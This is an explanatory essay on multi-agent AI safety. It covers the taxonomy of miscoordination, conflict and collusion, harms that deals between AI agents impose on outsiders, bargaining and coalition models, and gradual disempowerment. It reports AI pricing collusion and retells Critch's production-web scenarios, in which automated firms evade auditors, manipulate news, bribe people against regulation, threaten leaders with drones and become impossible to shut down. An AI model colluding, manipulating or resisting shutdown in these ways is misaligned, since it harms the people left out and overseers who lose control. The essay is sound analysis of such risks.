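# When AI agents cooperate well with one another and people lose

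## What are miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and which outcome is hard to place among them?

AI agents are software systems that pursue goals with some autonomy, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. They have begun to divide up work among themselves, negotiate prices and pay each other for services. Research on multi-agent safety studies what can go wrong in these interactions, including when each agent individually works as its maker intended. A widely used classification sorts the failures into miscoordination, where agents with a common goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals miss out on gains they could have shared; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete.

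Agents could cooperate openly and competently, as their owners wished, while people with no part in their arrangements lose income, resources or influence. This outcome is hard to classify as miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

### Agents, principals and outsiders

The agents now entering commerce typically run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result and plans again. An agent's principal is the person, firm or body it acts for, and is ultimately accountable for what the agent does.

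In an experiment at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, 69 employees each received $100 and an AI agent to trade for them in a classified-ads marketplace. The agents closed 186 deals, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Buy, Hire, and Pay Other Agents* (2026). The employees were the principals. A colleague without an agent who had hoped to buy one of the items sold would have been an outsider to that sale, meaning someone who is affected by an arrangement but is neither a party to it nor represented in it.

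The same person may be a principal in one deal and an outsider to the next, but some people are far more likely than others to be outsiders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. These people have no agent of their own, though a government, an employer or a relative may look after their interests in some dealings.

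Agents already trade in large numbers, though for small sums. Tech Times reported that by late April 2026, about 69,000 active agents had made more than 165 million payments over x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The payments totaled roughly $50 million, or about 30 cents each on average. Established companies are more cautious. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in insurance, finance and online retail and found that hardly any had deliberately connected agents across different parts of the business. Researchers therefore still rely largely on theory and experiments to study what happens when agents deal with one another.

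### How far objectives agree

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It classifies interactions by how the participants' objectives relate. For two agents, u₁(x) and u₂(x) denote how well an outcome x serves the first and second agent, respectively.

In a same-objective setting, u₁(x) = u₂(x) for every outcome x. An example is two agents that route the same firm's lorries and aim only to minimise the total fuel bill. Two agents that want the same prize do not have identical objectives if only one can win it, because each prefers the outcome in which it wins. Their objectives would be identical if they could win the prize only as a team.

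In a fully opposed setting, the two agents' payoffs, u₁(x) and u₂(x), always add up to the same total, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. Chess is the usual example.

In mixed-motive settings, the agents' goals partly align and partly conflict. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent, for example, both prefer a sale to no sale but disagree about the price. Nearly all real-world dealings are like this, and making agents more faithful to their principals does not change that, because the principals themselves want different things.

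### The three-way classification

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion by whether we want the AI agents to cooperate or compete, and by how far the agents' objectives agree. The report was published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems.

When we want agents to cooperate, the possible failure is miscoordination if their objectives are identical and conflict if their objectives only partly overlap. Fully opposed objectives are excluded because any deal that helps one agent hurts the other just as much, so there is no cooperation that could fail. When we don't want agents to cooperate, the failure is successful cooperation, which is called collusion.

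Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as the failure of agents with "a mutual and clear objective" to align their behaviour to achieve it. In a driving simulation, they trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Either convention works when all drivers share it, but this pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the training. The researchers expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' own objectives differ from the outcome people want and greater ability may make matters worse.

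Their definition of conflict is broader than the everyday one. It covers any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Suppose two people must divide $100. A 50–50 split is on the frontier, because neither can get another dollar unless the other gives one up. So are 95–5 and 100–0, because an outcome can be grossly unfair without wasting anything. But if the two go to court, spend $40 on lawyers and walk away with $30 each, the outcome is off the frontier, because an even split would have given both of them more.

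Wars and lawsuits count as conflict on this definition, and so does overfishing a lake, even without violence. Hammond and colleagues also give an everyday example in which an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose at leisure and cancel the rest. This benefits the user, but if every assistant does it, diners cannot find a table and restaurants are left with empty ones.

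Collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In ordinary usage the word also suggests secrecy, a victim and usually a broken law or rule, and writers on AI differ over how much of this to keep. Markets are the standard case, because customers depend on sellers competing. In 2017 petrol stations across Germany began to adopt algorithms that adjusted prices in response to rivals and other data. Assad and colleagues (2020), cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that margins rose by 28% where two stations faced each other, and by 9% across markets with more than one seller. This pattern suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together.

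The classification also includes seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. These are mechanisms that lead to failures, such as one agent knowing something that another does not. They can operate largely regardless of the agents' objectives or whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

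Hammond and colleagues leave some dangers outside the three failures. Of their thirteen case studies, one illustrates miscoordination, five illustrate conflict and two illustrate collusion, while the other five illustrate only risk factors. They also set aside any risk that could arise in much the same way from a single AI system, including the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making one system's goals match what people intend.

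### Cooperation that works, and people who lose by it

Suppose forty farms and a supermarket chain each have an AI agent. The chain's agent negotiates a separate long-term supply contract with each farm's agent, so the farms do not fix prices among themselves. The chain and every farm earn more than before. The terms are public and everyone keeps to them. But the town's wholesale market loses its suppliers and closes, and the corner shops and families who bought there pay more for food. They had no agent in the negotiations, and nobody consulted them.

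Four conditions together make a case like this hard to place:

- People wanted the cooperation. Buyers and sellers are supposed to make contracts, whereas rival petrol stations are supposed to undercut each other.
- The cooperation succeeded. No agent fell short of a shared goal, and the parties left none of their own gains unclaimed.
- It was open, without hidden messages or secret terms.
- The losers had no part in it. Had one of the farms come out poorer, the trouble would lie inside the bargain, and a better agent might have cured it. The families had no bargain to improve.

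The case would be easier to classify if any one of these four were missing. When all four are present, the classification depends on whose wishes count in deciding whether cooperation is desirable, and on whose losses count in deciding whether an outcome is wasteful.

Economists call this kind of effect on someone outside an arrangement an externality. The closure of a single wholesale market is ordinary in a commercial economy, but writers on AI safety worry about the same pattern on a much larger scale, up to the production web, researcher Andrew Critch's scenario in which automated companies trade mainly with one another and stop serving people. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds a reason to expect AI to worsen the problem. Developers can change what an AI system does within days, while people need weeks, months or years to learn new skills, pass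 laws or revise customs. The people affected by the changes may have no meaningful control over the choices behind them.

*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, closes by warning that mutually beneficial outcomes may be bad for society if the agents who reach them disregard everyone else's interests. It names collusion as one example, so there may be others.

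The wider literature has not settled where to place an outcome in which agents cooperate well and people lose influence as a result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists miscoordination, conflict and "undesirable collusion" in a passage on interactions between agents. A different chapter, on loss of control, covers gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI takes over roles in the economy, culture and the state. The outcome could fit in either place. One of the 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) linked the two topics, suspecting that interactions among millions of agents could be a key mechanism by which people lose track of the whole system.

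### What depends on the label

The choice of categories matters because testers and regulators work from lists rather than looking at every outcome. The same expert study defines multi-agent risks partly by incentives that lead to conflict or collusion. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes the multi-agent category in terms of collusion, cascading errors, leaked information, failed coordination and harmful behaviour that no single agent's designer intended. The last of these is broad enough to include the supermarket case, but it gives a tester little idea of what to measure. In its *New Memo* of September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for evaluations of risks "such as conflict, collusion and adversarial influence".

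Few such tests are in regular use, whatever they are called. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson looked for them in system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a new model. The only multi-agent evaluations Anderson found were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic measurements in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5. Anderson also cautions against treating collusion as the only way groups of agents can fail. In the supermarket example, a test that counted only the profits of the farms and the chain would record a complete success.

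Reid and colleagues attach a separate set of controls to each type of failure, some to prevent it and some to limit the damage afterwards. Their entry for algorithmic collusion covers coordinated behaviour that the governing rules prohibit, so those controls would not apply to a contract that broke no rule.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, separate problems that need technical fixes from problems of incentives. For miscoordination, they recommend shared communication standards and better error handling. They argue that conflict and collusion arise because agents follow their incentives, so the remedy is to change those incentives. In their model, an agent's payoff from a joint action a becomes uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a), where uᵢ(a) is the original payoff and Sᵢ(a) is a sanction for departing from prescribed behaviour. The agent does better by obeying if the sanction exceeds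 anything it could gain by departing.

The rules in this model can fail outsiders because they prescribe the joint action that gives the players the highest total payoff. A family that shopped at the wholesale market is not a player, so its loss does not enter the total unless the designers include it. If they leave it out, sanctions of the right size could enforce the supermarket contracts instead of correcting them.

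Calling the outcome collusion would suggest different remedies. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts measures that people use against cartels and other conspiracies. A companion to Pierucci and colleagues' paper, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), summarises these measures as sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, changes to market design, and governance. Some of them might help the families in the example, since a regulator could redesign the market, but leniency for whistleblowers would not, because the contracts were public from the start.

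## How can a deal that benefits everyone in it harm everyone else?

Two parties make a deal when each of them expects to gain from it. Its effect on anyone else matters to their decision only if a law, a reputation or a conscience makes it matter. In symbols, the change in total welfare that a deal brings about is

ΔW = Σᵢ Δuᵢ + Σⱼ Δuⱼ

where i runs over the parties, j runs over the outsiders, and Δu is the amount by which the deal leaves someone better or worse off. The parties choose by the first sum alone. (Strictly, each of them looks only at its own part of that sum.) When the second sum is negative and larger than the first, the deal leaves the world poorer and the parties sign it anyway.

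Adding up gains and losses in this way requires a common unit. Economists usually use money, which has a known bias. A $50 loss hurts a poor family more than it hurts a freight company, but both losses count the same in the total.

AI agents that serve their principals faithfully will also choose by the first sum. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tests contracts that language-model agents negotiate for themselves, starts from the principle that agents should cooperate only when they benefit each other. This protects each principal from a bad deal but leaves out the second sum. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of AI agents that operate people's online accounts, includes outsiders. A user, an agent and a platform together produce a surplus V, from which the model subtracts a cost K for harms such as privacy leaks and fraud. Third parties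 bear part of K. K shrinks as the agent's side invests more, so the harm depends partly on how much care the parties to the deal choose to take.

### Two agents and a street

Suppose a freight company's agent and a warehouse's agent negotiate a delivery schedule. The trucks will reach the warehouse along a residential street. The residents have no agent, and nobody consults them. The two agents can agree on light traffic or heavy traffic, or make no deal. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars a month, with the residents' losses from noise, fumes and broken sleep converted into money.

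| | Freight agent | Warehouse agent | Both agents | Residents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light traffic | 6 | 4 | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| Heavy traffic | 7 | 5 | 12 | −15 | −3 |

Both agents prefer heavy traffic to light and light traffic to none, so they agree on the heavy deal. Compared with the light deal, the extra trucks earn the two companies 2 more and leave the residents another 12 worse off. Better negotiators would have chosen the same deal, because it is the best available outcome for both agents.

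The light deal harms the residents too, but it leaves everyone taken together 7 better off. So harm to outsiders doesn't by itself show that a deal is bad.

Suppose the law lets the residents refuse the trucks. If no money can change hands, they will refuse both deals, and the light deal's net gain of 7 is lost. If the companies can pay them, the residents will want at least 3 to accept light traffic and at least 15 to accept heavy traffic. The companies earn only 12 from heavy traffic, so they can't afford it. They earn 10 from light traffic, so they can pay the residents anything from 3 to 10. If the freight company pays 3 and the warehouse pays 2, the three payoffs become (3, 2, 2), and everybody is better off than with no deal.

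### Losses that arrive through prices

The noise reaches the residents whether or not they buy or sell anything, and nobody profits from the noise itself. Economists call this a technological externality, even when no technology is involved. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives the examples of airport noise and of logging that destroys local people's livelihoods. It suggests that such cases can be understood as missing markets. An airline buys its fuel in a market, for example, but there is no market in which it has to pay for the noise it makes.

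Other losses come through changes in prices, and economists call these pecuniary externalities. Suppose the trucks are silent and electric, but the people on the street are self-employed drivers, whose rates fall because the warehouse no longer hires them. The drivers lose 15, but other businesses in town now pay 15 less for drivers. The effects on outsiders cancel out, so the heavy deal raises total welfare by 12, even though the drivers lose as much as the residents did from the noise.

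In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) explained why economists traditionally did not treat price effects as a source of inefficiency. When a price changes, one side of the market gains what the other loses. People also adjust what they buy and make, but if they were already doing the best they could at prices that reflected true costs, their adjustments to a small price change cause almost no loss. Greenwald and Stiglitz then showed that this argument fails when information is imperfect or some markets don't exist, which they took to describe "for practical purposes, all economies". Price effects can then do real harm, and some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off.

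Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) worked through a small example in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. Half the people make one good, half make another, and chance decides between two equally likely situations. Each group is twice as productive in one situation as in the other, and everyone must decide beforehand how much effort to put into preparing for each. Nobody can buy insurance, so people hedge by putting a lot of effort into the situation that suits them less. Each person's expected utility is 1.2091, but it would be 1.2106 if everyone hedged a little less. No individual can bring this about, because one person's output doesn't move the price. The improvement is only about a tenth of a percent, so the example shows that price effects can be wasteful, but not that they often matter much.

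With AI, the important price is the wage. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, treat the fall in wages from worker-replacing technology as a pecuniary externality. They ask what would happen if people could have insured against it before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators. Workers would have bought insurance against AI, and once AI arrived the winners would have owed them a payout. On this view, compensating workers makes up for the missing insurance market and so makes the economy more efficient.

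Korinek and Stiglitz explain why real workers hold no such policy. Workers would have had to buy it before anyone took AI seriously, which may mean that their ancestors would have had to buy it for them. Insurers can't easily write a contract about something that nobody has invented yet. And innovators who had promised away all their gains would have little reason to innovate.

A sceptic can reply that people aren't bound by a contract they never signed, and that taking money from today's winners is redistribution whatever it is called. But the drivers lose just as much when their loss is someone else's gain, and a larger total doesn't help them unless someone compensates them. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) finds that countries with less efficient safety nets gain more from influencing which technologies people develop.

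### Bargaining one's way in

The standard remedy for a direct externality was to restrain whoever caused it, by a tax, a ban or liability for damages. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that restraining them also does harm. Stopping the trucks would spare the residents but cost the companies money. Since somebody loses either way, Coase thought the question was whose loss to prevent.

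His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. The third steer in the herd destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable for damage, keeping that steer costs $3 in compensation. If the rancher isn't liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of it, so keeping it means turning that money down. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it brings in more than $3. As long as bargaining is free and the law is clear about who holds the right, the herd ends up the same size.

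The same is true of the trucks. Suppose the residents have no right to refuse them. Switching from heavy to light traffic is worth 12 to the residents and costs the companies 2, so any payment between 2 and 12 could bring about the switch. If the residents pay 4, split evenly between the companies, the payoffs are (8, 6, −7). The residents would not pay the companies to stop altogether, because the remaining trucks cost the residents 3 and earn the companies 10. Light traffic is the outcome whoever holds the right, and the total payoff is 7 in both cases.

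But the residents end up somewhere between 0 and 7 if they have the right to refuse, and somewhere between −15 and −5 if they don't, and in the second case they have to pay to do even that well.

### Why the bargain often fails

Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free, because someone has to find the people affected, agree on terms, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If 1,200 households live along the street, lighter traffic is worth $10 a month to each of them, which is hardly enough to justify an evening spent organising the neighbours. Each household would also do best if the others paid. For factory smoke, which may affect a vast number of people, Coase considered direct government regulation as an alternative to bargaining.

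The agents' speed adds to the difficulty. If two agents revise a delivery schedule every night and a residents' association meets once a month, the schedule the residents object to may no longer exist by the time they meet.

Several writers expect AI to remove much of this friction. *The Coasean Singularity?* describes AI agents as poised to dramatically cut the costs of searching, negotiating and transacting. Obadia (2026), in a research programme for the British agency ARIA, imagines agents that faithfully represent people, mobilise others and negotiate at little cost. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest version in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity.

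In an example from Krier that is close to the freight case, residents' agents charge a delivery truck to enter their street, perhaps because one family has a child with asthma. The truck's agent can pay or choose another route. Krier thinks the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly. To stop any one resident from holding out for a very high price, each resident would privately state the least they would accept, and software would combine the answers into a single offer. Public vouchers could cover agents for people who can't afford them.

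If all this worked, large numbers and slow meetings would no longer be much of an obstacle. Until then, easier bargaining may make matters worse, because it helps people who already have agents make more deals while everyone else finds it as hard as ever to join in.

Lack of money is harder to fix. If the residents have no right to refuse and can raise only 1 between them, the heavy trucks keep running, even though stopping them would be worth six times the cost. A right to refuse helps, but Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer who needs cash might sell such a right cheaply to a rich factory.

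Krier also accepts that agents can't decide who should hold the right, and leaves that to existing law and democratic politics. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) deals with authors, who already hold a right. They own the copyright in their work, so an agent could license it and collect the fees for them, though the paper still expects new kinds of market failure. The families who shopped at the closed wholesale market in the earlier example had no right over the farms' contracts, so even an excellent agent would have had nothing to sell for them and could only have offered the farms money.

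All these bargains also assume that people know how large the harm is. The table puts the cost of heavy traffic at 15, but real residents and companies would argue about the figure. Andrei and Garlappi (2025) point out in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* that taxes and bargaining both falter under such uncertainty and disagreement.

Even free and well-informed bargaining can fail if the people who make an agreement gain by breaking it. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model firms that replace workers with AI. A firm keeps all the savings from each job it automates. The displaced worker then spends less, but the lost sales are spread over all N firms, so the firm bears only 1/N of the loss. In their illustrative example with seven firms, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although their joint profit would be highest at 35%. If four firms made a pact to automate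 less and kept to it, they would automate 50%, while the other three would stay at 65%.

The pact is also unlikely to last. Each member would earn more by automating further, whatever the others did, and rivals can't easily see how much work a firm has automated. Giving each worker an AI agent to bargain with their employer would help a little, since severance pay replaces some of the lost spending. But the rest of the damage falls on other firms, which take no part in that bargaining. In the model, firms automate too much only if displaced workers lose income overall. If those workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

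### When a coalition forms

In this model the pact would help outsiders. The three firms that stayed out would sell more, and more workers would keep their jobs. So whether a group's cooperation helps or hurts everyone else depends on the case, and one branch of game theory provides ways to work it out.

Cooperative game theory studies which groups form and how they divide what they earn. In its simplest version, a function v(S) gives the amount that a group S, called a coalition, can obtain, regardless of how everyone else is organised. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) calls that independence a strong assumption. It doesn't hold for the residents, because how well they do depends on whether the two companies reach a deal.

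Partition function games, which Thrall and Lucas introduced in 1963, drop the assumption. A partition P divides all the players into coalitions, and V(S | P) is what coalition S gets under P. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) defines a game as having externalities if some coalition gets different amounts under two partitions that both contain it.

In the freight case, with F for the freight company, W for the warehouse and R for the residents, there are three partitions of interest:

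- If all three stay separate, each gets 0.
- If F and W form a coalition and R stays alone, the coalition gets 12 and R gets −15.
- If all three form one coalition, they get 7 between them.

The residents are 15 worse off in the second case than in the first, though they have done nothing. They would prefer the third case, but F and W already have 12 and won't join for less. That leaves the residents with −5 at best, the same limit as in the bargaining example. A right to refuse strengthens the residents' position in the second case, because F and W then get nothing from a deal that leaves the residents out.

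Coalitions can also benefit the people outside them. *Modelling transfer profits as externalities in a cooperative game-theoretic model* (2019) studies gas networks, where two cooperating players may send gas through a third player's territory, and the third earns money from the transit without joining the coalition.

Theorists often assume that all players will form a single coalition, and then ask how it should share its earnings. This simplifies the mathematics, but it would assume away the problem in the freight case, which is that the coalition excludes the residents.

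### Is more cooperative skill a good thing?

Researchers who wanted AI systems to cooperate better saw early on that this could hurt people outside the cooperating group. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposes a research programme on the skills that cooperation requires, such as understanding others, communicating and making commitments. It also includes a section on what could go wrong.

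They list exclusion and collusion as two ways that cooperative skill itself does harm. Exclusion harms people outside the cooperating group. Their examples include online reputation systems that help criminals trust one another, and a country whose growing unity endangers its rivals. Collusion undermines competition that benefits society, as when students share answers in an exam or firms coordinate their prices. The two overlap a little, since their examples of exclusion include rigged auctions. The heavy-traffic deal belongs with exclusion, because a freight company and a warehouse don't compete with each other.

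Dafoe and colleagues also worry about coercion. An agent that understands others well can find their weak points, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Coase had noticed something similar in the rancher, who might enlarge the herd just to be paid more for reducing it. He thought this would not affect the final number of cattle, but it does affect who ends up with the money.

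One remedy that Dafoe and colleagues consider is to favour skills that help cooperation more than coercion. This might include favouring contracts that bind several parties over commitments that one party makes alone. The remedy might reduce threats, but it would not help the residents, because the heavy-traffic deal is itself a valid contract.

Despite these dangers, they hypothesize that large increases in cooperative skill tend to make people better off on balance if the skill is broadly distributed. They give three arguments.

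The first is that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to the excluded is only a second-order effect. When many people become better at cooperating, the gains should often outweigh the harms. But "second-order" describes how the harm comes about, not its size. In the heavy deal, for example, the parties gain 12 and the residents lose 15.

Spreading the skill widely doesn't guarantee a good result either. Suppose that in each of three towns, a freight company makes a deal with a warehouse and sends its trucks through the next town. If all three choose heavy traffic, each town gains 12 from its own deal and loses 15 from its neighbour's deal, so it ends up 3 worse off. If all three choose light traffic, each town gains 10 and loses 3, so it ends up 7 better off, even without compensation. The argument therefore works if side effects are modest, or if the towns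 can also bargain with one another. Dafoe and colleagues themselves say that the argument's strength depends on the circumstances, and they call for more research.

The outcome looks worse if only some people have AI agents with this skill. Then one town keeps sending trucks to another, and the same people lose each time without any gains to offset their losses.

The second argument is that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, while improvements in cooperation add up. If two chess players both train, neither gains much of an advantage over the other. But improvements in coercion cancel out only if both sides improve. AI agents of similar ability might deter one another from coercion and deal peacefully, while a person without an agent would face a much stronger opponent than before.

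Dafoe and colleagues also note that single cells gave rise to larger organisms, and tribes to cities, states and a global economy, which suggests to them that large cooperative groups do better than small parasitic or rival ones. This history is stronger evidence that large groups are effective than that joining one was good for those who joined, and they mention themselves that multicellular life required restraints on individual cells. Human groups also grew by taking in more people, whereas an economy of AI agents could keep growing while fewer people took part in it. In that case, we could learn little from the historical trend about how people would fare.

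The skill does not have to be concentrated. Krier expects agents to become cheap, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than an ordinary person's. If everyone had a capable agent, the condition in the hypothesis would be met, but billions of people do not yet use generative AI, so that is some way off. Even then, if the residents had no right to refuse the trucks, a perfect negotiator could only improve their position from −15 to −5.

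## How could an economy run by cooperating agents stop serving people?

The trucks in the earlier example harm the residents of one street. Elsewhere in town, shops still want those residents as customers and employers want them as workers, so most businesses have a reason to treat them well. Several writers on AI risk ask what would happen if that reason faded across the whole economy. They answer with stories about the future that contain few numbers, so how plausible each story is depends largely on whether its people and agents would have a reason to take each step.

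### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several versions of the production web. The main one begins when researchers publish an algorithm that can handle language and make plans, and software companies turn it into a management assistant. The assistant studies a firm's cash flow, working methods and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can also direct their staff and even settle quarrels, so it takes over most of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind, and it spreads to nearly every industry.

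The most automated firms are the quickest trading partners. They can handle many deals at a time and come up with inventive terms, so they begin to trade heavily with one another. Their network grows to include suppliers of materials, property companies, builders, utilities and factories whose robots can make almost anything. Eventually the network can run without input from outside firms. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

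At first people benefit, because the network sells them plenty of goods at very low prices. But oversight falls behind. Banks are too slow for the automated firms, so the firms switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a useful paper trail. Each firm roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, but its software's actual goals depend on a mass of trained parameters that nobody can read. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether their companies still serve people or merely keep them content.

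By the time people agree that the companies' aims endanger them, the factories are well defended and supply most of what people need, so nobody can shut them down. The companies then have no reason to please anyone. Less and less of what they do benefits people, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

The agents in this story cooperate whenever two automated firms make a deal, since both firms gain. The firms also compete to produce fastest, which pushes each of them to automate further. Nobody intends harm. Managers want an easier job, boards want their company to survive, and regulators are trying to keep up.

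In a faster and less innocent version, organisations run entirely by software arrange business deals by email and take a share of the profits. Some secretly run news sites that publish true information about other companies, timed to make those companies more willing to deal. One organisation builds free houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, and many homeowners receive cars or yachts so that they won't press for regulation. Armed drones are sent to some heads of state who hesitate over a disarmament treaty.

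In the second year, three of these organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid fighting, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. The organisations are clearly cooperating successfully, but no human is party to the agreement. Because threats and manipulation came before the agreement, this version is weaker evidence that ordinary trade could lead to such an outcome.

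### Why the order of events matters little

Critch calls what drives these stories a robust agent-agnostic process. A process is robust if it tends to continue when something disturbs one of its participants. It is agent-agnostic if it doesn't much matter which participant performs which step. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times, and the group still arrives.

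In the production web, competitive pressure to produce is what stops the economy serving people. Critch tells the story once with managers losing their jobs first and once with engineers losing theirs first, and both versions end the same way. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose two firms need twelve days to complete a deal, with five for their managers, five for their engineers and two for their banks. If software cuts the managers' time to almost nothing, the engineers take up five of the remaining seven days, and a rival that also automates engineering can finish in the two days the banks need. If software replaces the engineers first, the managers take up those five days instead, and a rival can gain the same advantage by automating management.

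In Critch's main version, the firms bypass the banks, but in another version some banks automate and keep the business. Governments in that version also do better, at least for a while, by demanding regular reports on what the firms spend and how it benefits society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their own rules or fall behind. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find they could only achieve it through a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

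If Critch is right, correcting or closing one company would achieve little, because a competitor would take over its role. It may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to stop one member. Critch therefore wants researchers to study how agents interact as well as how to make each agent safe.

The stories all end the same way partly because Critch wrote them to illustrate one mechanism, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it. A reviewer of the post objects that they assume firms always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that automate. In the twelve-day example, inefficiency and customer resistance would slow the process, but they would stop it only if customers or laws rewarded the slower firms enough to make up for the lost business.

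### Why cheap goods would make harm hard to prove

The low prices in the story also make competition law less effective. In competition cases, American courts usually apply the consumer welfare standard, judging a firm's conduct by whether it has hurt buyers, for example through higher prices, lower output or worse products. In the production web, prices fall and output rises, so Critch expects it to be difficult or impossible to build a legal case against the companies.

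The families who lost their wholesale market could at least point to higher food prices. A displaced manager in the production web pays less for almost everything, but has lost a job and some influence over what the economy produces. Those losses are real, but the manager doesn't suffer them as a consumer. The most serious damage also lies in the future, and no single company causes it.

However, other branches of law have different tests. A factory that drained a town's water supply might break environmental or property law even if its products were free. The companies could escape those laws too only if regulators fell as far behind as they do in the story.

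Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described a similar economy in 2016. In Critch's summary, Alexander's "ascended economy" is a self-contained network of companies that operates without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. Critch adds that the steps toward such a network could happen in many different orders, with different companies or machines taking each one.

### Why institutions have needed people

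A company might neglect people when it no longer needs them, depending on how far it served them because it needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) centres its argument on companies' dependence on people, and extends the argument from the economy to culture and the state.

They describe two ways people keep large institutions useful to them. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The other is a side effect of being needed. An economy that runs on human work has to pay people for it, and other businesses then want to sell them things. In the United States, wages and other payments for work have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Thousands of strangers earn a living by supplying coffee, and coffee drinkers pay for it mainly with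 money they earn from other useful work.

States also rely on citizens for taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday obedience to the law, which has given governments a reason to provide schools and political rights. Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with states that live off oil, which have less reason to listen to the public because they can fund themselves without taxing it. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and some of them may refuse an order.

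Culture has also always depended on people to pass on beliefs and customs, though this dependence is easier to overlook. A harmful ideology can survive long, but one that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems could produce ideas and spread them among themselves, an ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

AI weakens all three ties by replacing the people. Firms that keep humans closely involved in decisions fall behind firms that don't. Workers and employers invest less in skills that machines may soon have, which makes the machines more attractive to use. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, and automated police don't refuse orders. People's deliberate control also weakens. For example, strikes have little force when employers can do without the strikers, as do boycotts when the boycotters have little money.

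Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than they do now, through investments or government payments, while their share of economic power shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

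### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can't be relied on to correct one another. If the economy stops paying people, the state can tax AI companies and share out the money, but they say this moves the problem to the state. Governments have listened to taxpayers partly because they needed tax money. A government that hands out AI profits to people who have no other income doesn't need taxes from them, so it has less reason to listen to them, and their dependence on its payments gives it power over them.

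Companies can use their profits to influence laws and public attitudes in harmful ways, as tobacco companies did for decades. AI companies already have reasons to resist rules that would reduce their profits, and they will be able to spend more on resisting them as they take a larger share of the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues say the process needs no deliberate scheme or power grab by AI systems. Firms compete for customers, and states compete for wealth and military strength. Some people act selfishly, and in the extreme version some governments become openly hostile to their citizens, but the decline doesn't start with anyone who wants to disempower humanity.

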